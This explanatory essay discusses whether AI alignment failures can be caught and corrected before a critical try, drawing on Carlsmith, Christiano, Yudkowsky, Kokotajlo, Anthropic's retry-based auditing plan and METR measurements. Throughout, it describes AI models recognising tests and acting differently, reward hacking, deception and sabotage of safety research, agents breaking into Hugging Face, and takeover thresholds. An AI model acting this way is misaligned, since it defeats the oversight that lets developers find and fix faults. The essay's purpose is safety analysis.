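People could avoid all four kinds of advantage by not building superhuman AI agents. Carlsmith largely set this option aside in 2024 because he expected people to build them. In November 2025, he announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He returned to the option in March 2026, after the move, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Writing on his own behalf, he argued that people should at least be "building the brakes", meaning gaining the ability to slow AI development if they get stronger evidence that safety requires it.

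Carlsmith thinks rivals could agree to slow down, though many people assume they never could because each would gain by rushing ahead whatever the other did. In his example with two countries, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first and 60% if the other country does. If neither rushes, the eventual chance is 10%.

Suppose your country values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, and something in between at 75. (These values aren't Carlsmith's.) If the rival rushes, your country can expect 50 from rushing too and 20 from holding back. If the rival holds back, your country can expect 50 from rushing and 67.5 from holding back. So it should do whatever it expects its rival to do. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, and cooperation is easier here than in a prisoner's dilemma because neither country gains by betraying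 the other.

These figures are based on the assumptions that going slowly makes AI much safer and that both governments know it. Carlsmith acknowledges that a country that doesn't believe in the risk may rush anyway.

A commenter on the 2024 essay pointed out that no organisation can stop everyone in the world from doing a particular kind of research. The nearest example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, works mainly by controlling physical materials. Carlsmith's partial answer is that frontier AI currently depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something physical to control.

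His main worries about international restraint are that it could concentrate power, centralise AI development, and lose ground to authoritarian governments. Centralisation also fits poorly with his 2024 advice to keep power spread out. If one international project held all the most capable AI, nobody else would have AI of similar ability to help contain it. Restraint could therefore give people more time to prepare for a critical try but also make a unilateral advantage more likely.

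### Learning about motives from safer cases

Another commenter on *On first critical tries in AI alignment* objected to reasoning about future AI agents in the abstract. The commenter said nobody worries that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, will coordinate to give everyone the wrong directions, though someone decades ago might have been alarmed to hear that by 2024 everybody would rely on an AI agent in their phone to find the grocery store. The commenter thought people could learn what AI agents will do only by carefully studying existing models.

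One reply was that Siri isn't capable of threatening forms of coordination. But the person replying agreed that by the time AI systems are capable of them, people may know enough about how those systems work not to worry. The argument for studying real systems is still relevant, but the Siri example has been out of date since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Carlsmith discusses such study at much greater length in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (August 2025). Researchers can safely train and test an AI only in situations where it has no real chance of going rogue successfully. But they also need it to behave well in situations where it does have a chance, and they can't check this directly without risking a loss of control. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

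On its own, it might not be so hard. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had the chance. The AI also doesn't have to behave well in every imaginable situation, only in the dangerous ones it will actually meet. But he lists five things that make the problem harder with advanced AI:

- **Judging behaviour.** Researchers may reward an AI for lying without realising it, as Magma does in Cotra's story.
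- **Producing good behaviour.** Developers can recognise *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to break its rules, but they still struggled to prevent them when he wrote.
- **Getting the right tests.** Nobody can find out how an AI would behave after someone had cured cancer, and tasks that last many months provide few examples. As AI gets more capable, fewer tests are safe. For example, people might be unable to talk safely at any length with a superintelligence that was very good at manipulation.
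- **Active opposition.** The AI may be trying to undermine the research.
- **Opacity.** Researchers don't understand much of what happens inside current models.

The fourth is the biggest difference from the moon landing, because no rocket part tries to pass its tests so that it can fail in flight.

Researchers also have some advantages they wouldn't have with Bob. They can put an AI through a huge range of situations at computer speed, work out which details cause bad behaviour, and see how its behaviour changes during training. Carlsmith thinks AI may soon be tested much more extensively than people are, even in jobs where trust matters most. Its motives might still be alien in some ways. In a later essay, he compares such an AI to image-recognition software that copes fairly well with unfamiliar pictures even though it probably doesn't classify them as people do.

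More powerful systems would face new kinds of dangerous situation, and each new kind would be another critical try. But Carlsmith thinks that if the first system behaved safely, people would have meaningful evidence that their approach was working, and could use the system to help prepare for the next one.

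## Whether failures caught early teach enough

Carlsmith hopes that one safe system would be evidence about the next, which requires lessons from weaker AI to carry over to stronger AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how well they will. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to "AGI Ruin", Christiano starts his list of disagreements by complaining that Yudkowsky often conflates two claims. Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then.

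Even if the critical attempt at alignment can't be repeated, studying earlier failures helps a great deal. Without such failures, people would have to solve alignment by thought alone, and Christiano agrees that solving a scientific problem that way is incredibly hard.

### What researchers can practise on

By 2022, researchers already had small models of alignment failures to study. They also had standards for understanding a model's internal workings that nobody could yet meet, so they could try and fail safely. Christiano expected them to get a lot of feedback about what works.

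Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin" that some problems will stay hidden, because a capable enough AI may change its behaviour to look aligned. Christiano replies that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance. He also thinks the hidden problems add little to the overall danger, because people will die anyway if they fail to solve deception, and if they do solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them.

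That argument assumes people will know whether they have solved deception. A method that removes only the lies testers can catch would look like a solution, which is one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that warning shots will be enough.

Christiano also denies that alignment methods have to work across one enormous jump in capability. He writes that no foreseeable way of building AI requires training a system at a low level of intelligence and then relying on the result at a very high one. Developers can keep training as capabilities rise. If a later system is a thousand times as capable as an earlier one by some measure, they might get there in ten doublings and check their methods after each. These checks help with anything that changes in proportion to ability, but less with changes in what an AI could get away with, which might all come in the last doubling.

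He also expects AI to help with alignment well before it can double the pace of AI research, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. People would have to judge those suggestions, but in his experience, checking research is much easier than producing it. He grants that this doesn't solve the problem, since people who can't solve alignment themselves have no guarantee that AI will.

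These points reflect Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky readily assumes a future AI will find some way to cause trouble that nobody has thought of, but doesn't give future researchers similar credit for finding a working version of a flawed safety technique.

Christiano makes a large concession in his list of agreements. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and running into failures they can't ignore. An airline won't buy an aeroplane that can't take off, so the manufacturer has to fix it. But a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve the problem until it is too late. People also won't be able to tell clearly from experiments which of their small models resemble the real danger. Christiano concludes that this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but affects the scientific one much less.

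### Learning a great deal and still failing

Yudkowsky answered this kind of objection at length on 4 May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He denies ever having said that people should ignore earlier AI and work everything out from theory. He claims that people can learn a great deal from earlier attempts and still not learn enough.

One of his examples is Mars Observer, a space probe that cost $813 million. NASA launched it in September 1992 and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that a valve had leaked small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted.

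NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. Yudkowsky thinks the mission would have failed much sooner without these advantages. But no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. He argues that AI researchers are in a worse position because they understand what happens inside their models far less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

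Experience can also make people confident of the wrong thing. France built the Maginot Line from 1929 using what it had learned in the First World War, and Yudkowsky thinks the forts would easily have won that war. French commanders estimated that an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops there. They disregarded war games suggesting that Germany might get through, and in 1940 the German army came through the forest.

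Another of Yudkowsky's examples is the Viking 1 Mars lander, whose engineers had planned for mistakes by letting it receive new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, its controllers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. Yudkowsky's point is that the lander was still inaccessible, because updates could repair some mistakes but not one that stopped it from receiving them.

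With AI, tests also differ from reality because they have to be safe. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether the same person would steal a billion, because they can work out which sum is worth stealing. Similarly, an AI weak enough to experiment on safely will know, if it reasons correctly, that it couldn't kill everyone.

These examples show that testing, experience and good science can all fall short. They don't show how often, because Yudkowsky chose them for having failed. Only the last comparison is about systems that can decide when to misbehave, and his argument depends mostly on it. But banks do find people they can trust with a billion dollars, using references, audits, divided responsibilities and the threat of prison, though that threat would do little to deter an employee who could overthrow the courts.

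Unlike Christiano, Yudkowsky concludes that sensible people would refuse to build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Good engineers, he writes, succeed at unforgiving projects mainly by taking on only the ones they understand extremely well. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that stops ageing would refuse rather than apply the methods of a Mars mission, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like.

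### Did his critics misrepresent him?

In his post, Yudkowsky accuses people at AI companies and elsewhere of straining to misunderstand him. He doesn't name them, so Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied underneath with quotations from Christiano, Carlsmith and two others. Habryka thought they all misrepresented the post's core idea to some extent, though some also made valid points.

One commenter argued that Christiano misunderstood the argument when he attributed to Yudkowsky the claim that people can't learn *anything* before the critical try. The commenter gave the example of a painter, Alice, who asks whether she will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent. If Bob replies that she is downplaying how much selling paintings helps with rent, he has misunderstood her question in the same way.

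Others defended the critics. All four quotations were older than the post, so they could not have misrepresented it. One reader went back to "AGI Ruin", noted that its other sections are extremely negative about what weak systems can teach, and rated how far each quotation was a strawman. Christiano's sentence got "25% strawman" for mild exaggeration, and the other three got 0%. One of those three was by the researcher Sam Marks, who had written that the talk of a first critical try "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries". The reader called that accurate.

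Christiano's wording seems too strong, since "AGI Ruin" says plainly that people can gather information beforehand. But he could replace "anything" with "enough" and still disagree with "AGI Ruin". A person can consistently believe that experiments are extremely valuable and that the ones companies are likely to run won't be enough.

Restating his view under the post, Marks said that every level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe that people can't recover from. He argues that work with weaker AI changes this probability so much that a forecast which left it out would be substantially worse. That work includes alignment research, strengthening the world's defences and getting useful labour out of the weaker systems. How much it helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. Marks accepts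 that there will be critical tries, but says the post didn't change his mind because it doesn't settle how useful this work will be.

### How different is the critical try from earlier ones?

Kokotajlo, in a long comment on *Irretrievability*, treats being a *first* try as a matter of degree. At one extreme, somebody launches a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere. At the other, astronauts fly to the space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip safely. The astronauts are different, but that shouldn't affect whether the capsule works. A try is *critical* if its failure would be unacceptable. People therefore need to worry about critical tries that differ from earlier ones in ways that matter.

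Even when a failure could kill everybody, people can sometimes practise safely first. With enough warning, for example, they could practise on harmless asteroids before having to deflect a large one heading for the Earth. The lessons ought to transfer well, because asteroids mostly follow the same simple laws of motion. A commenter who discussed this case pointed out that superintelligence offers nothing similar, since nobody can practise on it from a safe distance.

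Small satellites fall somewhere in between. A former aerospace engineer reported that until about 2009, around half of *cubesats*, cheap satellites made largely from ordinary components, never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell, but was still around 20%. He attributes most of the improvement to companies that launched many copies of one design and universities that bought parts which had already flown. So the record improved largely because later satellites were more like earlier ones.

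Kokotajlo thinks AI systems resemble their predecessors less than this, because developers try out many possible improvements separately, combine them in a new model, and then enlarge it. He also lists differences that would arise even if the model stayed the same. An AI running a whole research programme would meet arguments and discoveries it never met in testing, and might change its mind about what it wants. He compares this to testing a car for one day in a workshop and then driving it for ten years through Texan dust and Canadian snow.

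He considers it a huge difference that AI may recognise a test. He asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a setting for whether the flight is a test. Engineers have to set it to "yes" for every trial and can set it to "no" only when astronauts are aboard. Many other parts of the program depend on the setting, and nobody can read the code to find out how. Engineers would learn very little from a thousand perfect trials about how the capsule will behave with astronauts aboard. Current models may already have something like this setting, given how explicitly OpenAI's o3 has reasoned about whether it is in an alignment test.

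Two commenters suggested that people who agree about all these differences might still disagree about what follows from them. If the critical try differs from earlier ones in ten important ways, and each difference independently has a 5% chance of causing disaster, the total chance is about 40%. If each has a 0.5% chance, the total is about 5%. We can't tell from Yudkowsky's examples or Christiano's list which figure is closer for AI.

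### Several critical tries

Kokotajlo expects more than one critical try. He imagines a series of AI generations, each building and testing the next, with people less and less involved. Even if one generation is aligned, its successor might not be. The series ends well only if some generation finds an alignment method that works for all later ones.

He guesses that a single critical try, with the usual amount of human optimism, would go well about two-thirds of the time. Two independent tries at those odds would more likely than not include at least one failure. But treating the tries as independent assumes that people learn nothing from the first one, which is the point in dispute. The table uses an invented rate of learning to show how much this assumption matters.

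| Number of critical tries | Chance of surviving them all if nobody learns | Chance if each success halves the risk of the next try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% |
| 3 | 30% | 51% |
| 5 | 13% | 48% |

If people learn from each try, the first one accounts for most of the total risk. If experiments on weaker AI also cut the risk of the first try from a third to 10%, the chance of surviving all five tries rises to about 82%. So what people learn before any critical try may matter more than everything they learn afterwards.

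Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic than the two-thirds figure because he also accounts for secrecy, poor understanding and, above all, racing between companies. He puts the chance that companies lose control of their AI at something like 80% or 90% if they carry out their present plans. His overall estimate of catastrophe is lower because countries might agree on rules first.

He describes two ways such rules could help. Very realistic tests, combined with ways to stop models from recognising them, would make a critical try less of a first try. Monitoring, backup defences and rewards for AI that cooperates would make that try less critical. The second approach seems more dependable, because it doesn't require knowing in advance which differences will matter. But a backup can itself be part of the failure, as the Viking controllers found.

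### Learning a lesson and acting on it

Christiano's distinction between the scientific and the institutional problem fits the 1986 Chernobyl explosion better than Yudkowsky's own account of it. Yudkowsky mentions the reactor as a design that almost worked. According to a commenter with knowledge of Soviet nuclear engineering, at least two people had independently calculated that a reactor of that type could explode under the same conditions in which it later did, and had described this in classified reports. Officials considered the technical fix too expensive for such a small risk, so they used the manuals to forbid operators from letting the reactor get near those conditions. But the control room didn't display the quantity that operators needed to watch, which a computer in another building had to calculate.

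If this account is right, the Soviet Union had learned enough to prevent the accident but didn't act on what it knew. More experiments wouldn't have helped much. Secrecy kept the result from people who might have insisted on the repair, and the repair would have cost money immediately.

Kokotajlo reports something similar from role-playing exercises at the AI Futures Project. In several of them, AI systems that were only mildly superhuman told their company's chief executive that they couldn't reliably align the next generation without more time. The players acting as executives overruled them because competitors would otherwise get ahead or the company needed smarter AI to win a war. A game is weak evidence about what real executives would do, particularly when many of the players already expect a race. But it does show that an accurate warning from a trustworthy AI may not be enough to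 make a company wait.

The same objection came up when a reader asked whether better tools for reading a model's internal workings could help. One respondent placed much of their remaining hope in such tools, which could turn a critical failure into an ordinary one by catching it early. Someone else replied that the company would carry on after catching it, since otherwise OpenAI would catch up, "and then they die". That reply goes too far if it means that detection never changes what companies do. But it does raise the question of how much delay a company will accept once it knows about a failure, which a laboratory experiment can't measure.

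### A plan that depends on retries

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) turns Christiano's side of the argument into a procedure. It proposes that developers worry less about aligning a model perfectly and build many independent ways to catch a misaligned one, so that they can try again.

The developer starts with a model trained on a large body of data, then trains it further to be helpful and honest. During this further training, auditors look for signs of misalignment in several ways at once, such as examining the model's internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find something, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and train again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, then release the model gradually and watch how it behaves. If a new warning sign appears, they go back to looking for a cause.

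The plan depends on two predictions: that the warnings will stop after a fairly small number of rounds, and that once they stop, the model will very probably be aligned. Anthropic says it isn't certain of either, and admits that the approach mostly gives up on confident, principled arguments for safety. It expects people's understanding of AI to resemble today's machine learning more than today's aerospace engineering. Yudkowsky could cite that expectation as support for his view, since Mars Observer failed even with aerospace engineering.

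Anthropic gives the training of Claude 3.7 as an example of a correction. Evaluations of partly trained versions found *reward hacking* on programming tasks, meaning that the model earned its reward without doing the task as intended. Adjusting the training reduced this but didn't eliminate it. The company also reports that several separate methods in its first large auditing trial, run under fairly favourable conditions, revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary testing didn't readily show. In 2025 it knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught.

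This is evidence that people can find and reduce faults in the models they have. The last claim is less reassuring than it sounds, because a list of known cases leaves out any that nobody has noticed. The claim would be true whether there were no undetectable cases or several.

No single test is good enough, so the plan calls for about half a dozen. If six tests each miss 40% of misaligned models and their misses are independent, only about 0.4% of such models would pass them all. But if 5% of misaligned models can recognize a test, at least 5% may pass no matter how many tests there are. It is therefore more important that the misses be independent than that there be many tests, and independence is difficult to establish.

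Each time auditors catch a model and developers change the training in response, they also slightly favor models that the auditors won't catch. Anthropic thinks developers with an excellent set of tests might repeat this thousands of times without making the tests much less reliable. With only two or three tests and some bad luck, even a handful of rounds could be too many.

The number of rounds is also evidence of how hard the problem is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, or hard, so that one in a hundred does. In both cases, the tests catch 99% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. For simplicity, assume also that developers learn nothing from one attempt that would improve the next.

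| First attempt to pass the tests | Chance that this model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3% |
| 3rd | 8% |
| 5th | 19% |
| 11th | 48% |

The tests are equally good in every row, and no model has become better at evading them. Ten consecutive failures are simply a strong sign that alignment is hard, and when aligned models are rare, a larger share of the models that pass are misaligned. Developers who really understood and fixed each fault would do better than this. But a company that announces success after a long run of failures should be more suspicious of its result than one that succeeds quickly, and commercial pressure will push it to be less suspicious. Anthropic says that a developer whose attempts keep failing in consistent ways should change plans and explain why alignment seems so difficult.

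### Where the retries would stop working

Anthropic limits the plan to early systems with roughly the abilities of human experts. It argues that such a system would have enormous trouble evading every test, because it would have to hide its intentions in both its written reasoning and its internal workings, and tell real opportunities to misbehave from many artificial ones. AI much better than people at reasoning about safety might evade tests in ways no human tester would think of. Developers might then finish the procedure with a model that only appeared aligned.

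The company hopes that by then early systems will be doing much of the safety research. This is close to Christiano's hope that AI will help with alignment before it is catastrophically dangerous. Relying on early systems in this way also moves the critical try earlier. If they secretly sabotage the research meant to make their successors safe, people may lose their chance to correct the problem even while the AI is still unable to take over. A commenter on *Irretrievability* similarly thinks most of the difficulty lies in handing the work to AI systems that will do it well.

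The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave an early indication of how corrections go outside a planned procedure. It offers some reason for hope, because it was a serious failure in capable systems and everyone involved survived and could study it.

The incident also shows that testing itself can let a failure out. Developers are supposed to be able to fail safely during an evaluation, yet the damage reached another company. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their training only after a series of such incidents. The agents also didn't test the correction severely, because they weren't trying to keep control of anything and hadn't planned for an investigation.

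If such break-ins now become rarer, the new training may be working, or the penalties may have taught the model to wait, as Cotra argues they can. Anthropic suggests an experiment that could help distinguish the two. Researchers who know exactly which tests a model will face deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past those tests to commit a severe but fake misdeed. If they succeed, the tests aren't good enough, and developers learn where to improve them without anyone getting hurt. If they fail, the company gets only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can build only a few of the very many possible misaligned models and can't build one smarter than any that exists today.

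## How much time gradual progress leaves for corrections

Finding a fault in an AI system, working out its cause and testing a repair can take months, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Gradual progress helps only if people can finish one correction before they need the next.

### From a four-year doubling to a one-year doubling

Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This can take as little as five years, with output growing by 19% a year for four years and by 100% in the fifth. By then the world economy is four times its original size. If each later doubling also took a quarter as long as the one before, the next would take three months and the one after that about three weeks.

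In practice growth would probably speed up more evenly. The table starts from 3% growth in year 0 and multiplies the growth *rate* by the same factor every year. (The factors are invented.)

| What happens to the growth rate each year | First year with growth above 10% | First year in which output doubles | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rises by half | Year 3 | Year 9 | 6 years |
| It doubles | Year 2 | Year 6 | 4 years |
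| It triples | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |

All three count as slow by Christiano's measure. A government that waited for 10% growth before acting would have two to six years, minus the time statisticians need to publish the figures. If Kokotajlo is right that the point of no return may come before growth speeds up, it could have less time, or none.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano writes that he doesn't expect a slow takeoff to feel slow. He thinks AI will more likely take years than decades to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, and he sees "a real chance that it's months". He believes most people wildly overestimate how long this will take. AI might go from doing a tiny part of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years. He says this makes alignment harder and that people aren't collectively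 prepared for it.

He is less gloomy than this might suggest because he expects AI to speed up alignment research too. If research goes twice as fast, 28 months' worth of it fits into 14 months. But some parts of a correction don't speed up. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. If a safety fix needs six months of research and five months of approval by a regulator, AI that makes the research six times as fast cuts the total only from eleven months to six.

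### Why a lead shrinks as progress speeds up

How long a company can stop to fix something without falling behind also depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

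He argues from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the entire world of 1910. So a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered them. If progress were ten times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and if it were a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States.

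The leader can use everything other people publish and add its own secrets, so it doesn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo explains a mistake he later found in this in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Say a company has 100 secret ideas and its closest rival discovers 100 a year, so the rival is a year behind. If AI then makes everyone ten times faster, the rival can find the same 100 ideas in about five weeks. The leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

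He compares the two projects to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. He compares published research to a strong wind pushing both cars. If the wind provides most of the acceleration, the distance grows only a little, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

A lead of fixed length becomes more powerful as progress speeds up, but the leader will find it hard to keep the length fixed when most progress is shared. Kokotajlo still thinks one company could do this if it did about 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. A reader suggested that secrets might also become easier to keep, because spying and leaking wouldn't speed up as much as research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but didn't know whether it would help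 enough.

A lasting lead is bad for correction because one company's mistake may be enough to decide everything, but a shrinking lead is also bad because it leaves the company less time to look for mistakes. A developer a year ahead could spend six months fixing a serious fault and still be first, whereas a developer five weeks ahead would lose first place by fixing almost any serious fault.

### From sixteen hours to a month of work

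Time horizons allow a more direct, though rough, estimate of the time available. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a later forum post, puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. It also considers a slowdown that returns the doubling time to seven months by the end of 2026.

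A model with a horizon of 16 hours would need 3.4 doublings to reach a working month, which is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long. The table compares the time those doublings would take with two assumed response times: three months to find, repair and retest a technical fault, and two years to pass a law and begin enforcing it.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | Technical fixes, one after another | Laws |
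|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 12 months | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 months | 14 months | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 months | 24 months | 8 | 1 |

People could make many more than four corrections in total, because different teams can work on different faults at once. The limit of four applies to successive attempts to fix the same fault, since each attempt has to wait for the result of the last. Four attempts may be plenty for an ordinary bug, but they seem few for something like deception, where a fix that appears to work may only have hidden the problem.

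The figures for laws are worse. If legislators start work on a law when the best systems have 16-hour horizons, and the horizon doubles every four months, the law will take effect when systems can do projects that take about six working months. A law that gives a regulator general powers might still be good, but one written around what systems could do when drafting began would be badly out of date.

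The window measures how much AI changes while people respond. It doesn't predict when correction will stop working, because nothing in particular happens when AI reaches a 167-hour time horizon. An AI that completes half of all month-long software projects may be nowhere near able to take over, and one with a shorter horizon might be dangerous in some other way.

It also starts at the limit of what current tests can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks at the start of the year, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. If a model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, the test can't show whether its abilities extend slightly or far beyond them.

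Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, a model starting at 5 hours would take 20 months to reach a horizon of one working month, while one starting at 66 hours would take only 5 months. Lee therefore thinks nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

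Other errors could make the horizons look too long. METR (2026) examined its modelling assumptions and found that correcting for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. If horizons double every four months, a 30% reduction would add only about two months to the window, because growth that fast soon makes up for a constant percentage error.

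The kind of work matters more. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight than for software, and a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet at making coffee in the real world. At four months per doubling, horizons take about two years to grow by a factor of 40 to 100. People would therefore have longer to respond to an AI that needed to run a factory than to one that only needed to write programs.

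In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, and that the chart covers only software development and leaves out reliability. This is a strong objection to forecasts about business, because a business can't rely on an accountant who gets half the accounts wrong. It is weaker against forecasts about danger, because an AI that succeeded in half its attempts to escape from a data centre would be alarming, although its failures would give people some warning.

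### Is AI already speeding itself up?

The table assumes a constant doubling time, but the window would be shorter if AI sped up AI research. METR published the best evidence so far on 5 November 2026, after an eleven-week review of internal data at Anthropic. The review was meant only to find out how fast one company was moving, and it took nearly as long as a technical fix does in the table.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain of its overall judgement and wouldn't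 have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that using AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that figure very uncertain. Staff mostly used AI as an assistant rather than leaving it to work alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported informal polls in which users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

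If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor as the index, the 3.5-month doubling time would fall to about 1.75 months, and the window in the first row of the table would shrink from 12 months to 6. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for that factor, the window would range from nine months down to four. Nobody has measured horizons growing this fast, so these figures only illustrate how much the window depends on whether the acceleration is real.

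METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

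There are three reasons for caution. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. METR acknowledges that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from records of real work inside AI companies. He finds that AI could complete research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for things like ambiguous instructions. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Exponential growth can close a gap like that, but Naam says OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.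 He also mentions that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

Going from 16-minute tasks to tasks that take a working month would require 9.3 doublings. That would take about three years at four months per doubling and nearly five and a half at seven, or longer if Naam is right about the slower trend. His figures are for 80% success, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, but they suggest there would be years to make corrections.

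METR's own results partly support Naam. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. With up to $10,000 each, GPT-5.5 improved the training speed by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while two older models made no improvement that held up when checked.

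Both sets of findings could be right, since AI may be improving quickly at well-specified tasks and slowly at messy ones. That combination could make correction harder than either trend alone would. AI should get better at hacking quickly, because breaking into a computer has a clear test of success. Working out whether a model is secretly misaligned has no such test, so AI's ability to help with it may improve more slowly.

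### Would three more years change the conclusion?

In 2025, people from MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Redwood Research argued online about how much a longer window for corrections would help. "The Problem", MIRI's essay against building superintelligence, had claimed that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outstrips every human at it almost immediately. A critic replied that this was false of chess, essay writing and programming, among other things. One of the essay's defenders admitted that the essay had exaggerated, but asked whether three years with near-human AI would change the conclusion.

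Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought gradual progress would make an AI takeover about three times less likely, though he still put the chance at about 35%. In the years when AI systems were near human level, people could see that AI was a huge deal. They could also use those systems for alignment research, study when and why they misbehaved, and get their help in guarding against stronger ones.

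Another critic gave a 60% chance that AI wouldn't start scheming until some time after it had surpassed the best human experts at nearly everything. The critic gave perhaps a 35% chance that both this would happen and people would have enough time to hand alignment work over to such systems successfully.

MIRI's side replied that people who plan to use the window are too confident about what it will look like. One defender listed several hopes, such as AI solving alignment or researchers learning to read models' internal workings, but thought these hopes would tend to fail together. The defender preferred to aim for a pause.

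Yudkowsky denied that gradual progress removes the problem. He compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Whatever its owners learn from the baby has to apply to an adult that can burn the city down, and he asked what difference it makes if the dragon "matures in a decade instead of a day".

Shlegeris agreed that some risk remains, but did not agree that the lessons will probably fail to carry over. He distinguished the level of ability at which AI starts wanting to take over from the level at which it could succeed. If AI starts plotting long before it could win, researchers can catch it and try out remedies. If it becomes far more capable than people before it starts plotting, researchers can use its help. He saw no strong reason for the two levels to be close together, but noted that fast progress shortens the time between them. If they are six doublings of the time horizon apart, researchers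 would have three and a half years between them at seven months per doubling, but only one year at two months per doubling.

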